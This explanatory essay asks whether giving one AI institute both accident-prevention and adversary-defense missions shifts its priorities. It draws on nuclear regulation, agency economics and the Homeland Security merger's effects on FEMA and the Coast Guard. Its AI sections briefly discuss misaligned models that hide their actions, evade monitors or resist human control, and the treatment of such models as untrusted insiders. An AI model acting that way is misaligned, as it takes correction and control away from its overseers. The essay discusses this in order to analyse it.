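# Does combining accident prevention and adversary defense in one AI mandate change its priorities?

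## What is the difference between preventing accidents and defending against adversaries?

Governments protect the public from both accidents and deliberate harm. Accidents include a pipe breaking, a pilot misreading a dial, or a computer program doing something its makers never planned. Deliberate harm comes from people such as saboteurs, thieves and hackers. In English, preventing accidents is usually called safety and defending against adversaries is usually called security. In older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each has its own rules, specialists and habits. Some public bodies do both jobs, including the institutes that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The UK and US governments have since removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, which raises the question, also faced in older fields, of whether a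 body with both jobs ends up favoring one of them.

Nuclear power has the clearest official definitions. The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines nuclear safety as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the limiting of their consequences. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorized access and other malicious acts. Both aim to protect people, society and the environment, as the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) points out, but they prepare for different events. Safety analysts start from earthquakes, hardware failures and human mistakes, while security analysts start from people who deliberately try to get around the protection.

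Accident prevention is work to stop unintended harm, while adversary defense is work to stop harm by people who intend it and adapt to the defenses they meet. The methods differ so much because adversaries adapt.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. Alice wants Bob to know whether her message has arrived intact, so she uses a public formula to compute a short number from it, called a checksum, and sends both. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives. If static has altered it, his number will almost certainly differ from hers, and he knows to ask for the message again. But if Eve intercepts the message and rewrites it, she can compute a new checksum for her version, and Bob won't detect the change. To prevent this, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that depends on both the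 message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold, so Eve cannot produce the right number for her version.

The checksum does what its designers built it for well, but making it more accurate against static would not have helped against Eve. The authentication code also creates a new job, because someone now has to keep the key secret. It does not replace every protection against accidents either, because it can reveal that a message has changed but cannot repair the damage. Error-correcting codes can repair damage caused by noise.

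Risk is also calculated differently. Suppose a fault appears in one use out of a million. An engineer with good records can estimate that rate and decide whether the expected damage justifies the cost of a repair. But an attacker who learns how to trigger the fault can trigger it every time. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, conclude that past failures are a reasonable guide to future accidents, rare surprises aside, but a poor guide to attacks, for which defenders have to plan around the worst case and the weakest link. Mathematically, an engineer preventing accidents minimizes the *average* loss over the situations a system is likely to meet, while a defender minimizes the *maximum* loss over all the situations an opponent can bring about.

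If a safeguard and its backup each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. This calculation justifies a lot of ordinary safety engineering, but it no longer holds if an adversary can disable the safeguard and then look for the backup.

Accident prevention and adversary defense also have different standards of proof. Security researchers tend to reject a defense once a single attack gets through it, but a measure that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidents. Qi and colleagues warn that an organization focused on strong defenses may neglect such cheap measures, and that one focused on preventing accidents may overlook what a capable attacker could do.

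The contrast has limits. Past failures help only where the record of them is long enough, and the newest AI models have no such record. Some cases also fall between accident and attack. Qi and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved in 2016 when users provoked it, as an example of the trouble casual users can cause out of curiosity or for fun.

### Working habits, and the words for them

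The two methods have produced different kinds of evidence. Drawing on engineering standards, *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) reports that safety engineers use hazard analyses and failure rates, while security engineers use threat models, which describe what could cause harm, by what route and with what means. Security engineers then show which attack paths they have blocked and how well their controls work. Failure rates come from counting, but estimates of what a hostile group can and would like to do come largely from intelligence and police work, so that work calls for different people.

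Aviation has separate systems for the two tasks. To prevent accidents, people enforce standards for aircraft and operating procedures. Passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and armed officers on board protect against attackers. Qi and colleagues note that the two systems rely on different expertise, resources and outside partners.

Accident prevention and adversary defense conflict most openly in how they handle information. If a plant reports a faulty valve, every other plant with that valve can replace it, but if it reports a gap in its guard schedule, an intruder can read the report too. CNA, Canada's nuclear industry association, says that safety gains from transparency while security relies on confidentiality. European nuclear regulators agree, and WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019) lists this difference first among the points where safety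 and security work meet. The difference has also affected diplomacy. When US officials considered helping other countries protect their nuclear weapons and materials, they often found safety techniques easier to share, because details of security measures could expose weaknesses in their own systems.

Vocabulary further complicated those talks. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Russian has *bezopasnost*. Zhao argues that the single word makes it easier to miss things. In his example, the engineers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker could invalidate this claim by bypassing the signature check on software updates and changing how the car perceives the road. A reviewer who treats this as an *anquan* problem may ask for a more complete hazard analysis but not a threat model. Zhao wants Chinese engineers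 to use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security. His example is hypothetical, and he does not show that real reviews have gone wrong this way.

Having separate words for safety and security does not guarantee clarity either. Qi and colleagues searched Touvron and colleagues' 2023 technical report on a language model and counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of them about attacks on the model. Even in nuclear work, where English has long had both terms, the IAEA advisers' 2023 report *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* found that differing uses of terms could hamper cooperation, and it recommended one common glossary.

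### Where AI risks fall

The terms are even less settled in AI. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent alone. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Qi and colleagues also use intent, but they start with what needs protecting. In their account, safety work protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from hostile outsiders.

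The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ on misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a weapon. Suppose a criminal openly asks a chatbot for malicious code and the chatbot supplies it. Lin and colleagues class preventing such intentional misuse as security. On the test that Qi and colleagues use, this is a safety failure, because nobody has damaged the system and the victims are in the outside world. It becomes a security matter when the criminal uses a trick to get past the model's refusals, because the refusals are then a part of the system under attack. Qi and colleagues conclude that work against misuse needs both disciplines. This seems to describe the work better, and Lin and colleagues partly concede it when they list a chatbot's avoidance of "inherently harmful instructions" under safety.

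They also disagree about the remedy. Lin and colleagues want narrower terms, so that researchers and funders know which problem the money is for. Qi and colleagues accept various definitions as long as any plan explicitly includes both goals. They worry that academics will call for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security without saying so, and that officials used to the narrower meaning will leave it out.

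Official uses of the term "AI safety" have mostly covered both accidents and adversaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by a large international group of experts, defines a safe AI system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". A safety institute that uses this definition already has to consider adversaries.

Sorting risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent is more useful than relying on the words "accident" and "adversary". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe four groups of risk. In misuse, the user is the adversary, as when a hacker uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In a mistake, there is no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance,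 overloads it and causes a blackout. Ordinary testing and safety engineering suit such malfunctions well. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, so the paper treats the AI itself as the adversary. Structural risk covers harm that arises among many people, organizations and systems without any single one being at fault.

Misalignment causes the dispute over how to classify loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. No developer wants this, so judged by intent it is an accident. Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both put it under safety, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it under malfunctions. But accident statistics assume that failures do not seek out gaps in the defenses, and a system that hides what it is doing or works around its monitors undermines that assumption.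 Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, goes further and counts the containment of "potentially malicious AI agents" as part of AI security.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects to treating the AI as an independent opponent. A model that "goes rogue" has crossed a line that people drew, in a situation they failed to foresee, and its behavior comes from data, ratings and rules that people supplied. Singhal would also draw the main boundary between safety and security differently. Safety would mean that society tolerates the risk from a whole system, including its users, while security would mean enforcing a policy that the owner wrote, often around a single component. By that standard, much of what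 AI companies call safety is already security, because it keeps a model within limits that the company chose.

The objection is strong on who is to blame, but it matters less for the choice of method, since a model that evades its monitors needs to be treated as an opponent whoever is responsible for it. Loss of control thus begins as an accident, but in its active form, where a system resists human control, it shares many remedies with security. A security body could treat it as a natural part of its work or drop it as somebody else's problem, and the word "security" does not determine which. In the passive form, people come to rely on AI so heavily that they give up control without any system resisting them, and tools against intruders offer little help.

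Bias does not fit well in either category. Both papers on AI safety and AI security put it under safety, which is correct if harms are sorted by intent, since developers seldom set out to discriminate. But a biased model may work exactly as its training led it to, without any malfunction or attacker, and the people who study fairness form a separate community. Damage to free expression is similarly hard to classify. It makes sense to treat such societal harms as a third category, because an organization could drop them without changing its work on accidents and attackers.

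### Four changes that look alike

A public body's mandate is the set of instructions it works under: its name, its founding law, directions from ministers, its budget lines and the office it reports to. People who discuss "combining safety and security" may mean any of four changes.

A government can merge two bodies, putting staffs that had separate budgets and chiefs under one chief, or it can add a mission to an existing body. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk when it issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Singapore gave an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre, the role of national AI safety institute, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024).

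A government can also rename a body that already had both missions, as the UK did when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute originated at the 2023 Bletchley summit, whose declaration named both "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". The US counterpart, which has changed its name twice since mid-2025, is harder to classify. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of AI behavior can establish, describes the UK body as renamed and the US body as replaced, and interprets both changes as signs that catastrophic risk is losing its place as the main public theme. However, a body's public theme can change well before its work does, or without any change in its work.

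A government can move one task to another agency. If an AI institute hands its work on bias to an equality regulator, the institute's list of risks gets shorter, but total public effort may stay the same or grow.

Whether two missions were merged or an organization was only renamed affects what counts as evidence. A merger makes the missions compete for the same money and the same chief's attention, so a later decline in one of them is at least a plausible result of the merger. A new name does not by itself move staff or money. If priorities shift after a renaming, the name may have worked as a signal to managers and job applicants, or the same ministers may have changed the budget and the instructions in the same month.

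A real change in priorities should be visible in the risks a body evaluates, the people it hires and the threat models it uses. Institutes publish some of their AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Job advertisements and staff backgrounds show whether new posts go to engineers and alignment researchers or to people from intelligence and policing. Threat models are the hardest to observe and can change while everything else looks the same. For example, an institute might test an AI agent on a simulated power grid before and after a change of mandate, and report both tests under the same heading. The evaluators would first check whether the agent overloads a line by mistake, and after the change whether a hacker can make it do so.

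## Why would putting both missions in one body favor one of them?

A body with two missions has to divide its staff, money and attention between them, and some simple arithmetic shows how one mission can lose out. Suppose an agency has a budget B and spends a on accident prevention and d on adversary defense, so that a + d = B. Its leaders choose the split that maximizes

r_a ln(a) + r_d ln(d)

The weights r_a and r_d stand for what the leaders gain from progress on each mission, such as fewer disasters, praise from a minister or next year's funding. The natural logarithm, ln, gives each mission diminishing returns, so going from 10 to 20 units of work adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

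At the best split, a little extra money would do equally well in either mission. One more unit of accident work adds about r_a/a, and one more unit of defense adds about r_d/d. Setting these equal, with the two amounts adding up to B, gives

a = B · r_a/(r_a + r_d)

With a budget of 100 and equal weights, accident work gets 50. Suppose a new mandate or a shocking attack triples what the leaders gain from defense. The weights become 1:3 and accident work falls to 25, although r_a is the same and nobody thinks accidents matter less. If the budget then doubles to 200, accident work returns to 50, which is still only a quarter of the total.

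A mission's share is its fraction of the total effort, while its level is the absolute amount of effort it gets. Crowding out happens when less work is done on one mission because another takes the staff, money or attention. A smaller share does not prove crowding out, because the level may have held steady or risen. If the budget in the example had grown only to 150, accident work would have fallen from 50 to 37.5. Someone who sees only percentages, such as shares of job advertisements or published tests, cannot tell these cases apart. Budgets can mislead too, because more money does not give a director more time and may not quickly bring in scarce specialists.

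The weights are inputs to the formula, so it doesn't explain why one of them would grow. Economists and political scientists have several explanations, which differ on which mission would gain weight.

### The pull of measurable work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines workers who have several tasks and an employer who can measure the results only imperfectly. One example is paying teachers according to their students' scores on tests that cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. In earlier models the worker usually had one task, so a stronger reward produced more work. With two tasks, the reward also affects how the teacher divides time between them, and some of the extra time spent on basic skills is taken from everything else.

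In their model, the best reward for basic skills is V₁ − kV₂, before a correction that weakens it when test scores are noisy. V₁ is the value to the employer of a little more work on basic skills, and V₂ is the value of a little more work on thinking skills, which nobody can measure. k is the amount of thinking-skills work the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic-skills work. If both values are 10 and the teacher drops half a unit, the best reward is 5. If the teacher drops a full unit, it is zero, even when the tests measure basic skills perfectly. But work on basic skills can also increase work on thinking skills. If each extra unit of the first leads the teacher to do half a unit *more* of the second, k is −0.5 and the best reward rises to 15.

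Sometimes the neglect is total. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the contractor can shift effort freely between them, any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put no effort into the rest. The client does better to pay a fixed fee, because people do some work willingly without a bonus, and a contractor who gains nothing by favoring one part of the job will divide the effort as the client asks. Total neglect can't happen under the budget formula, where the logarithm means each mission always gets some money.

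*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the same logic to government agencies, although they seldom receive bonuses. The US Congress can instead summon agency heads to unpleasant hearings, change agencies' budgets, and widen or narrow their powers. If Congress judges agencies by what it can measure, they will do too little on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with the measurable ones. According to Biber, this can happen without lazy officials or an industry capturing its regulator. It can happen even when officials want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress is unsure that they do and relies on measurement.

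Agencies cannot always solve the problem by measuring better. Many must protect rare species, for example, which are often secretive and hard to detect. Biber adds that agencies need committed staff, but that staff committed to the main mission may resist new ways of measuring a secondary one.

Combining the missions does not always favor security. In an industry with long accident records, accident prevention may be easier to measure, because analysts can count failures but not the attacks that a guard deterred. The newest AI models have no such record, so security may have the advantage there. An evaluator can show a minister a working trick for getting past a model's safeguards, but has less to show for studying a loss of control that has not happened. Some security work on these models is still hard to measure, such as judging what a hostile group would do with one.

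Giving accident prevention and adversary defense to separate agencies may still leave measurable and unmeasurable work competing inside each agency. Holmstrom and Milgrom also let an employer divide many tasks between two identical workers. In the best arrangement, each task has only one person responsible for it, and one worker takes the tasks that are hardest to monitor while the other takes the easiest. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. A government that separates accidents from adversaries is dividing the work by the source of harm instead of by how easily it can be monitored.

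### Careers and culture

Officials also think about their next job. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, modeled how this affects them in agencies with several missions. Drawing on this work, Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, explains that people work hard partly to show employers how able they are. Each added task makes it harder for employers to tell talent from luck, so hard work does less for an official's reputation and officials do less of it. Dewatripont and colleagues find that the problem is worse when missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is really pursuing. They also find that officials have stronger incentives when they specialize.

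So far this means less effort on both missions, without favoring either. But a preference could develop once outsiders agree on what to look for. If ministers and future employers expect a body to stop hackers, its staff can best prove themselves by stopping hackers, which confirms the expectation. On this reasoning, putting "security" in a body's name could make its mission less fuzzy and raise its total effort, while shifting that effort toward stopping attackers.

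The political scientist James Q. Wilson put more weight on what staff believe their job to be. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he argued that tasks outside an agency's culture get less energy and fewer resources than those at its center, and that "conglomerate agencies rarely can develop a sense of mission". Carrigan gives the example of the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency that once also had to collect the government's oil and gas revenue. A federal commission reported in 1982 that this had become a secondary matter in its offices. New tasks can also damage the old culture. Staff at the Social Security Administration saw themselves as advocates for the people it paid, and having to start judging disability claims nearly tore the agency apart.

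An organization's culture tends to favor the group that arrived first or is larger. In a merger, that may be the larger agency. When a government only renames a body, the staff and their habits stay, so culture should at first protect the older mission. That mission would decline later, as people with other backgrounds arrive.

### Starving a mission on purpose

The neglect described so far is unintended, but Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that politicians sometimes intend it. A president who dislikes what an agency does but lacks the votes to repeal the law behind it can propose moving the agency into a security department and giving it new security duties with no new money. The old duties stay in the law, but managers have to take staff away from them. In the budget formula, this keeps B at 100 and raises r_d, so accident work loses 25 units without anyone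 voting for a cut.

Cohen and colleagues use the example of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created from 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. President George W. Bush first opposed such a department, then proposed one far larger than any rival plan. They think Bush partly wanted to avoid losing a major legislative battle, but also saw a chance to advance domestic policies unrelated to security. They note that the White House pressed for the largest possible department although some of its own aides saw risks to security, and that many legislators and agency employees understood the threat to the agencies' older duties. Bush also pledged that the reorganization would need no extra revenue, and the White House was willing to consider including even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Cohen and colleagues think these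 choices make little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the older duties.

The evidence of intent is circumstantial, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how far the president and his advisers consciously schemed. A president who only wanted a huge reform to look cheap would have made the same pledge about money. But whatever the motive, new duties without new money have to draw resources from somewhere. Cohen and colleagues also conclude that the merger harmed security work itself, so one mission can lose without the other gaining.

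### The case for merging

The two missions often need the same people and equipment. Before Congress voted on the department, the Heritage Foundation's *Why a Multi-Use Approach Is Essential to the Success of the DHS* argued that similar resources and methods could meet many security and non-security challenges. In this situation, k is negative and work on one task helps the other. In AI, an evaluator needs access to a model, computers to run it on and skill in drawing out its abilities, whether the worry is a hacker or a malfunction.

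Suppose two agencies have budgets of 50 each, and each must spend 20 on test equipment, leaving 30 for the work itself. A merged agency with 100 buys the equipment once and has 80 left. If the missions have equal weight, each gets 40, up from 30. If adversary defense has three times the weight, accident prevention gets only 20, less than it had on its own. In this example, a merger helps accident prevention only if it gets more than three-eighths of the remaining money.

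A merged body also has one chief who can settle trade-offs, such as whether to publish a flaw when safety and security staff disagree. Separate agencies may argue for years, or each may assume the other is handling it. Carrigan found such problems in US offshore oil before 1982, when the Bureau of Land Management handled the steps before a lease and the Geological Survey managed the lease afterwards. This split led to neglect, duplication and turf wars, and the government combined the work in a new body, the Minerals Management Service. Carrigan concludes that two goals can conflict even when the daily tasks behind them depend on each other. A single chief doesn't guarantee balance, however, because that person may settle every dispute in favor of the same mission.

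Another advantage of a merged agency is flexibility, which Carrigan models formally and discusses again in a later article, *Clarity or Collaboration* (2017). Politicians set budgets before they know how conditions will change. If attacks surge while accidents stay rare, a merged agency can move people at once, but two agencies with fixed budgets cannot. This flexibility is most valuable when changes in conditions affect the two goals in unrelated ways, but that is also when leaving an agency unsure of what politicians want does the most harm. In the model, an unsure agency hedges by dividing its effort more evenly than it otherwise would, which is the opposite of crowding out. A clear signal in favor of security would remove that hedge, and the agency could then easily move people away from accident work.

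Finally, security attracts political support, and some of the resulting money may reach the other mission. The Heritage Foundation expected the Coast Guard to be better placed to get modern equipment inside the new Department of Homeland Security. *‘Securing’ the Nation* (Cuéllar 2009) gives an older precedent, the Federal Security Agency (1939–1953). Presidents and officials used the vagueness of the word "security" to build coalitions for social welfare and regulation. *Crisis Bureaucracy*, which Cuéllar wrote with two co-authors three years earlier, cites the same agency as a sign that politicians mix domestic and security work to gain control over it. The two readings are compatible, since a president can want both control of a program and more support for it. The effect on the older mission then depends on what that president wants from it.

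### Do agencies with several purposes perform worse?

The broadest evidence comes from Carrigan's comparison of 144 US federal agencies. It uses scores that the White House budget office gave government programs between 2002 and 2008 for how well they met their goals. The 38 agencies that both regulate and do something else, such as collecting revenue or running a service, averaged 47.90, against 56.94 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and political leaning.

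This supports the common belief that mixed agencies do worse, but not the belief that one mission gains at the other's expense. The mixed agencies scored 49.00 on their regulatory programs and 48.23 on the rest, so on average they did about equally well on both. The averages could still hide agencies that neglect regulation and others that neglect everything else. Carrigan also tested mixing regulation with six other kinds of program, including research, loans and grants, and found a statistically significant drop in scores for only one, services that federal employees provide directly.

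Confusion about goals explains only part of the gap. In surveys, 29.1 percent of employees in the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere. Accounting for this difference shrank the gap by 14 percent. Carrigan attributes much of the rest to the difficulty of coordinating tasks, though the statistics do not measure coordination directly.

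Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. A body that tests AI models for both malfunctions and misuse does not have this conflict unless it must also promote the companies that make those models.

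The scores may be politically biased, since officials of a Republican administration produced them and agencies with a conservative leaning scored markedly higher. The comparison also cannot show that mixing purposes caused the low scores. The purposes it examined were regulatory and non-regulatory, so the pattern may not hold for a body that combines accident prevention with adversary defense.

Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service also suggests that structure alone doesn't explain why an agency favors one mission. After the 2010 Gulf oil spill, critics blamed the agency's combination of safety oversight, oil leasing and revenue collection. But the core of the revenue staff worked in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf, and Carrigan found little sign that their work had led the agency to neglect safety. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, which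 made such neglect possible. Carrigan concludes that the pressure to drill came mainly from Congress, presidents and public opinion, and that a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure.

### Predictions for hiring, evaluations and threat models

None of these works deals with AI institutes, but each account suggests what to look for in one that gains a stronger security mandate.

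| Account | Hiring | Evaluations | Threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: Holmstrom and Milgrom, Biber | More people for work with countable results, in either mission | Tests with clear scores replace open-ended studies | Dangers that a test can score push out those it cannot |
| Careers: Dewatripont and colleagues | Specialists in the mission that outsiders watch | Tests that demonstrate skill in that mission | One leading threat that outsiders easily recognize |
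| Culture: Wilson | Slow change, since staff recruit people like themselves | Old tests continue under the new name | The old picture lasts until newcomers outnumber the old staff |
| Political design: Cohen and colleagues | Managers fill security posts with existing staff | Older tests lapse, though the duty stays on paper | Politicians add new threats but no money to study them |
| Merging: Carrigan, Heritage Foundation | People who can work on both missions | One set of tests serves both | Accidents and attackers appear side by side |

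The budget is the best evidence for distinguishing deliberate starvation from the other explanations. If an institute gets new security duties and enough new money to pay for them, its accident work may shrink as a share of the budget without anyone having starved it. Timing helps to identify the effect of culture, which should delay a change, whereas ministers and job applicants can respond to a new name within months. Testing the measurement explanation also requires looking within the security work. If managers are favoring whatever they can count, they should also be cutting security studies that produce no score, such as research into what hostile groups intend.

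## What happened to disaster relief and the Coast Guard in a counter-terrorism department?

In March 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Coast Guard moved into the new Department of Homeland Security. FEMA had been an independent agency that helped states prepare for and recover from disasters, most of them natural. The Coast Guard, previously part of the Department of Transportation, rescued people at sea, maintained buoys, broke ice, policed fishing grounds and intercepted drug smugglers.

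FEMA and the Coast Guard both had security missions before the merger. FEMA's plans had covered terrorism long before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Coast Guard already patrolled ports, though this took less than 4 percent of the mission hours of its ships, boats and aircraft. The merger gave these security missions more weight, as its supporters intended. According to the research institute Brookings, advocates of consolidation had argued before the attacks that terrorism was getting too little attention, and that bringing the scattered work together would give it priority.

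### FEMA's earlier changes of direction

FEMA was itself created by a merger. In the late 1970s, several federal agencies handled natural disasters and civil defense (protecting the population in wartime), and they sometimes worked against each other. After state and local leaders complained, President Jimmy Carter combined more than 100 programs into one agency in 1979, according to a Hoover Institution account.

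Later presidents shifted FEMA's focus from natural disasters to counter-terrorism and back. Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, argues that the Reagan administration used FEMA for counter-terrorism and that its work on natural disasters suffered. Under President Bill Clinton, a new director, James Lee Witt, expanded the natural-disaster programs from 1993 while keeping the agency ready for emergencies of any cause, which the profession calls "all hazards" planning. Witt also put more resources into mitigation, or reducing damage before a disaster happens. The Illinois Times credits these changes with reversing FEMA's reputation for being unfocused and ineffective.

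All of this happened while FEMA was independent, so a president and a director could change its priorities without moving it into another department. Perrow thinks counter-terrorism took over FEMA's disaster budget and skills again after 2001. By then, the threat and the agency's place in government had changed at the same time.

### Planning scenarios and grants

In *Homeland Security* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the department was preparing firefighters, police and other first responders. Planners started from 15 National Planning Scenarios, descriptions of large emergencies written by a White House council. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear bomb, anthrax, nerve gas and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and a flu pandemic. The council left out ordinary floods, the country's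 most frequent natural disaster, as well as industrial and transportation accidents.

Officials told GAO that they worried less about planning for natural disasters because they had long experience, seasonal patterns and actuarial data to draw on. They also chose to consider how bad an event would be rather than how likely it was, since nobody could confidently estimate the chance of an attack. People defending against adversaries usually reason this way, but this reasoning shaped a list that was also meant to cover storms and epidemics. Some state and local officials doubted that the list reflected real risks. GAO was also concerned that, without probabilities, it was unclear how the department would decide which gaps to fund first.

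Natural disasters were better documented, and officials treated that as a reason to give them fewer places on the list. The theory that agencies favor measurable work does not explain this choice well.

The scenarios influenced the resulting plans less than one would expect from the ratio of 12 to three. Planners derived about 1,600 tasks from the scenarios, identified about 300 as critical and grouped these into 36 capabilities that responders should have. GAO found that 30 of the 36, such as search and rescue, were useful in any kind of emergency. One expert described the response at the Pentagon on September 11 as five familiar routines carried out together: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

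Five of the six remaining capabilities concerned prevention, for example by analyzing intelligence, which has no equivalent for hurricanes. The sixth was protecting critical infrastructure. The department had narrowed the threat to terrorists in describing this work, even though many of the tasks would also have reduced damage from storms and earthquakes. Shatterproof glass, for instance, protects people from flying fragments in either a bombing or a gale.

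The shift toward terrorism was clearer in grant funding. For fiscal year 2005, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to the three largest grant programs for responders, all explicitly focused on terrorism, and about $960 million to programs for all hazards. Terrorism programs received about 71 percent of the total. The two largest programs had grown from about $109 million and $21 million in fiscal year 2001 to almost $1.1 billion and $885 million.

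Funding for all-hazards programs also grew over those four years, but more slowly, so its share of the total fell. The administration's proposal for 2006 would have cut all-hazards grants by a quarter in one year, to about $720 million, while raising terrorism grants to about $2.6 billion. Most of the cut was to fire department grants, which would have dropped from $715 million to $500 million.

Of 39 responder departments that answered a question about federal training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Officials in ten departments said they were far more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. They wanted equipment they could use for both, partly to stop it from "rotting on the shelf", as one official put it. The Department of Homeland Security replied that its rules allowed this, and for 2005 it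 promoted the flexibility more openly.

GAO did not choose the departments at random, so these numbers cannot be generalized to responders nationwide. Some answers supported the emphasis on terrorism, since 12 departments named radiological and biological attacks among the emergencies they were least prepared for. Nobody could tell how much the grants had improved or weakened the response to either kind of emergency, because there were no common standards for measuring it.

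### What the Katrina inquiries blamed

GAO released its findings on August 11, 2005. Less than three weeks later, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. The responders GAO interviewed had complained about grants to local departments, while much of the criticism after Katrina concerned late evacuations, slow decisions and missing supplies. The interviews were therefore less useful for predicting the federal response than Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested.

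The congressional inquiries blamed both organization and people. A House of Representatives committee reported in February 2006 that emergency managers had warned for years of FEMA's declining readiness. Many of them traced the decline to the loss of experienced staff and the separation of preparedness work from FEMA. The criticism about preparedness applied directly to the merger, because the department had given most preparedness grants to a different office, whose core came from the Department of Justice. This left FEMA to respond to disasters with less control over how states prepared for them.

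The same committee also found that Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, had used his emergency powers late or not at all. It criticized the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans for delaying a mandatory evacuation until less than a day before the storm arrived, although forecasters had warned them well before that. A Senate committee reported in May 2006 that leaders had failed at every level of government. It faulted FEMA's director, Michael Brown, for going to the White House instead of Chertoff. The senators wanted to replace FEMA with a stronger agency inside the department, so they evidently did not think that moving disaster relief out of the department was the remedy.

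Birkland and Waterman concluded that the US system of shared responsibility among federal, state and local governments explained some of the failures, but that the national focus on homeland security, with less attention to natural hazards, was at least as much to blame for the loss of capacity. But besides the merger, that focus included the grants Congress approved and the priorities the president set, both of which could have existed without the department.

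FEMA's history before 2001 also makes it harder to blame the merger alone. The agency had a poor reputation when Witt took over in 1993, even though it had been independent for more than a decade. Inexperienced leaders could have weakened it again without the merger.

### Coast Guard hours and results

The Coast Guard kept much better records than FEMA of how it divided its effort. Crews reported how many hours each ship, boat and aircraft spent on each mission. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) compared the hours for fiscal year 2003 with the yearly average for the two years before the September 11 attacks. It also compared the hours with the measures the Coast Guard used to judge its results.

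| Mission | Hours a year before the attacks | Hours in 2003 | Change | Result in 2001 and 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port and coastal security | 19,291 | 254,640 | more than twelvefold rise | No measure yet |
| Defense readiness | about 6,000 | nearly 40,000 | +518% | Units ready for combat: 67%, 78% |
| Stopping undocumented migrants | 29,642 | 53,559 | +81% | Migrants stopped: 82.5%, 85.3% |
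| Icebreaking | 11,935 | 17,217 | +44% | Days waterways closed: 7, 7 |
| Buoys and other navigation aids | 112,148 | 110,456 | −2% | Collisions and groundings: 1,677, 1,523 |
| Keeping out foreign fishing boats | about 8,000 | about 6,700 | −16% | Incursions seen: 219, 153 |
| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 | −22% | Lives saved among people in distress: 84.2%, 87.7% |
| Enforcing domestic fishing rules | 91,255 | 67,576 | −26% | Fishermen obeying rules: 98.6%, 97.1% |
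| Stopping illegal drugs | 122,694 | 69,268 | −44% | Cocaine seized: 11.7%, 2003 figure not yet available |

The Coast Guard's budget had grown by 32 percent after inflation, and its total hours by 39 percent, from about 534,000 to 741,000. Even so, search and rescue hours fell by more than 18,000, and their share of the total dropped from roughly 15 percent to 9 percent. All-hazards grants, by contrast, had grown more slowly before 2006 but had not shrunk.

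Most of the new port patrols did not take hours from other missions. Port security gained about 235,000 hours, largely because of new boats, while the five missions that shrank lost about 98,000 in total. More than half of the lost hours were in drug interdiction, which the Coast Guard counted as a homeland security mission after the department's founding law took effect, so port security was displacing another security mission.

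Results stayed about the same or improved even as hours fell. The Coast Guard saved a slightly larger proportion of people in distress, and there were fewer collisions and groundings. Fishermen's compliance fell slightly but stayed just above the Coast Guard's target of 97 percent.

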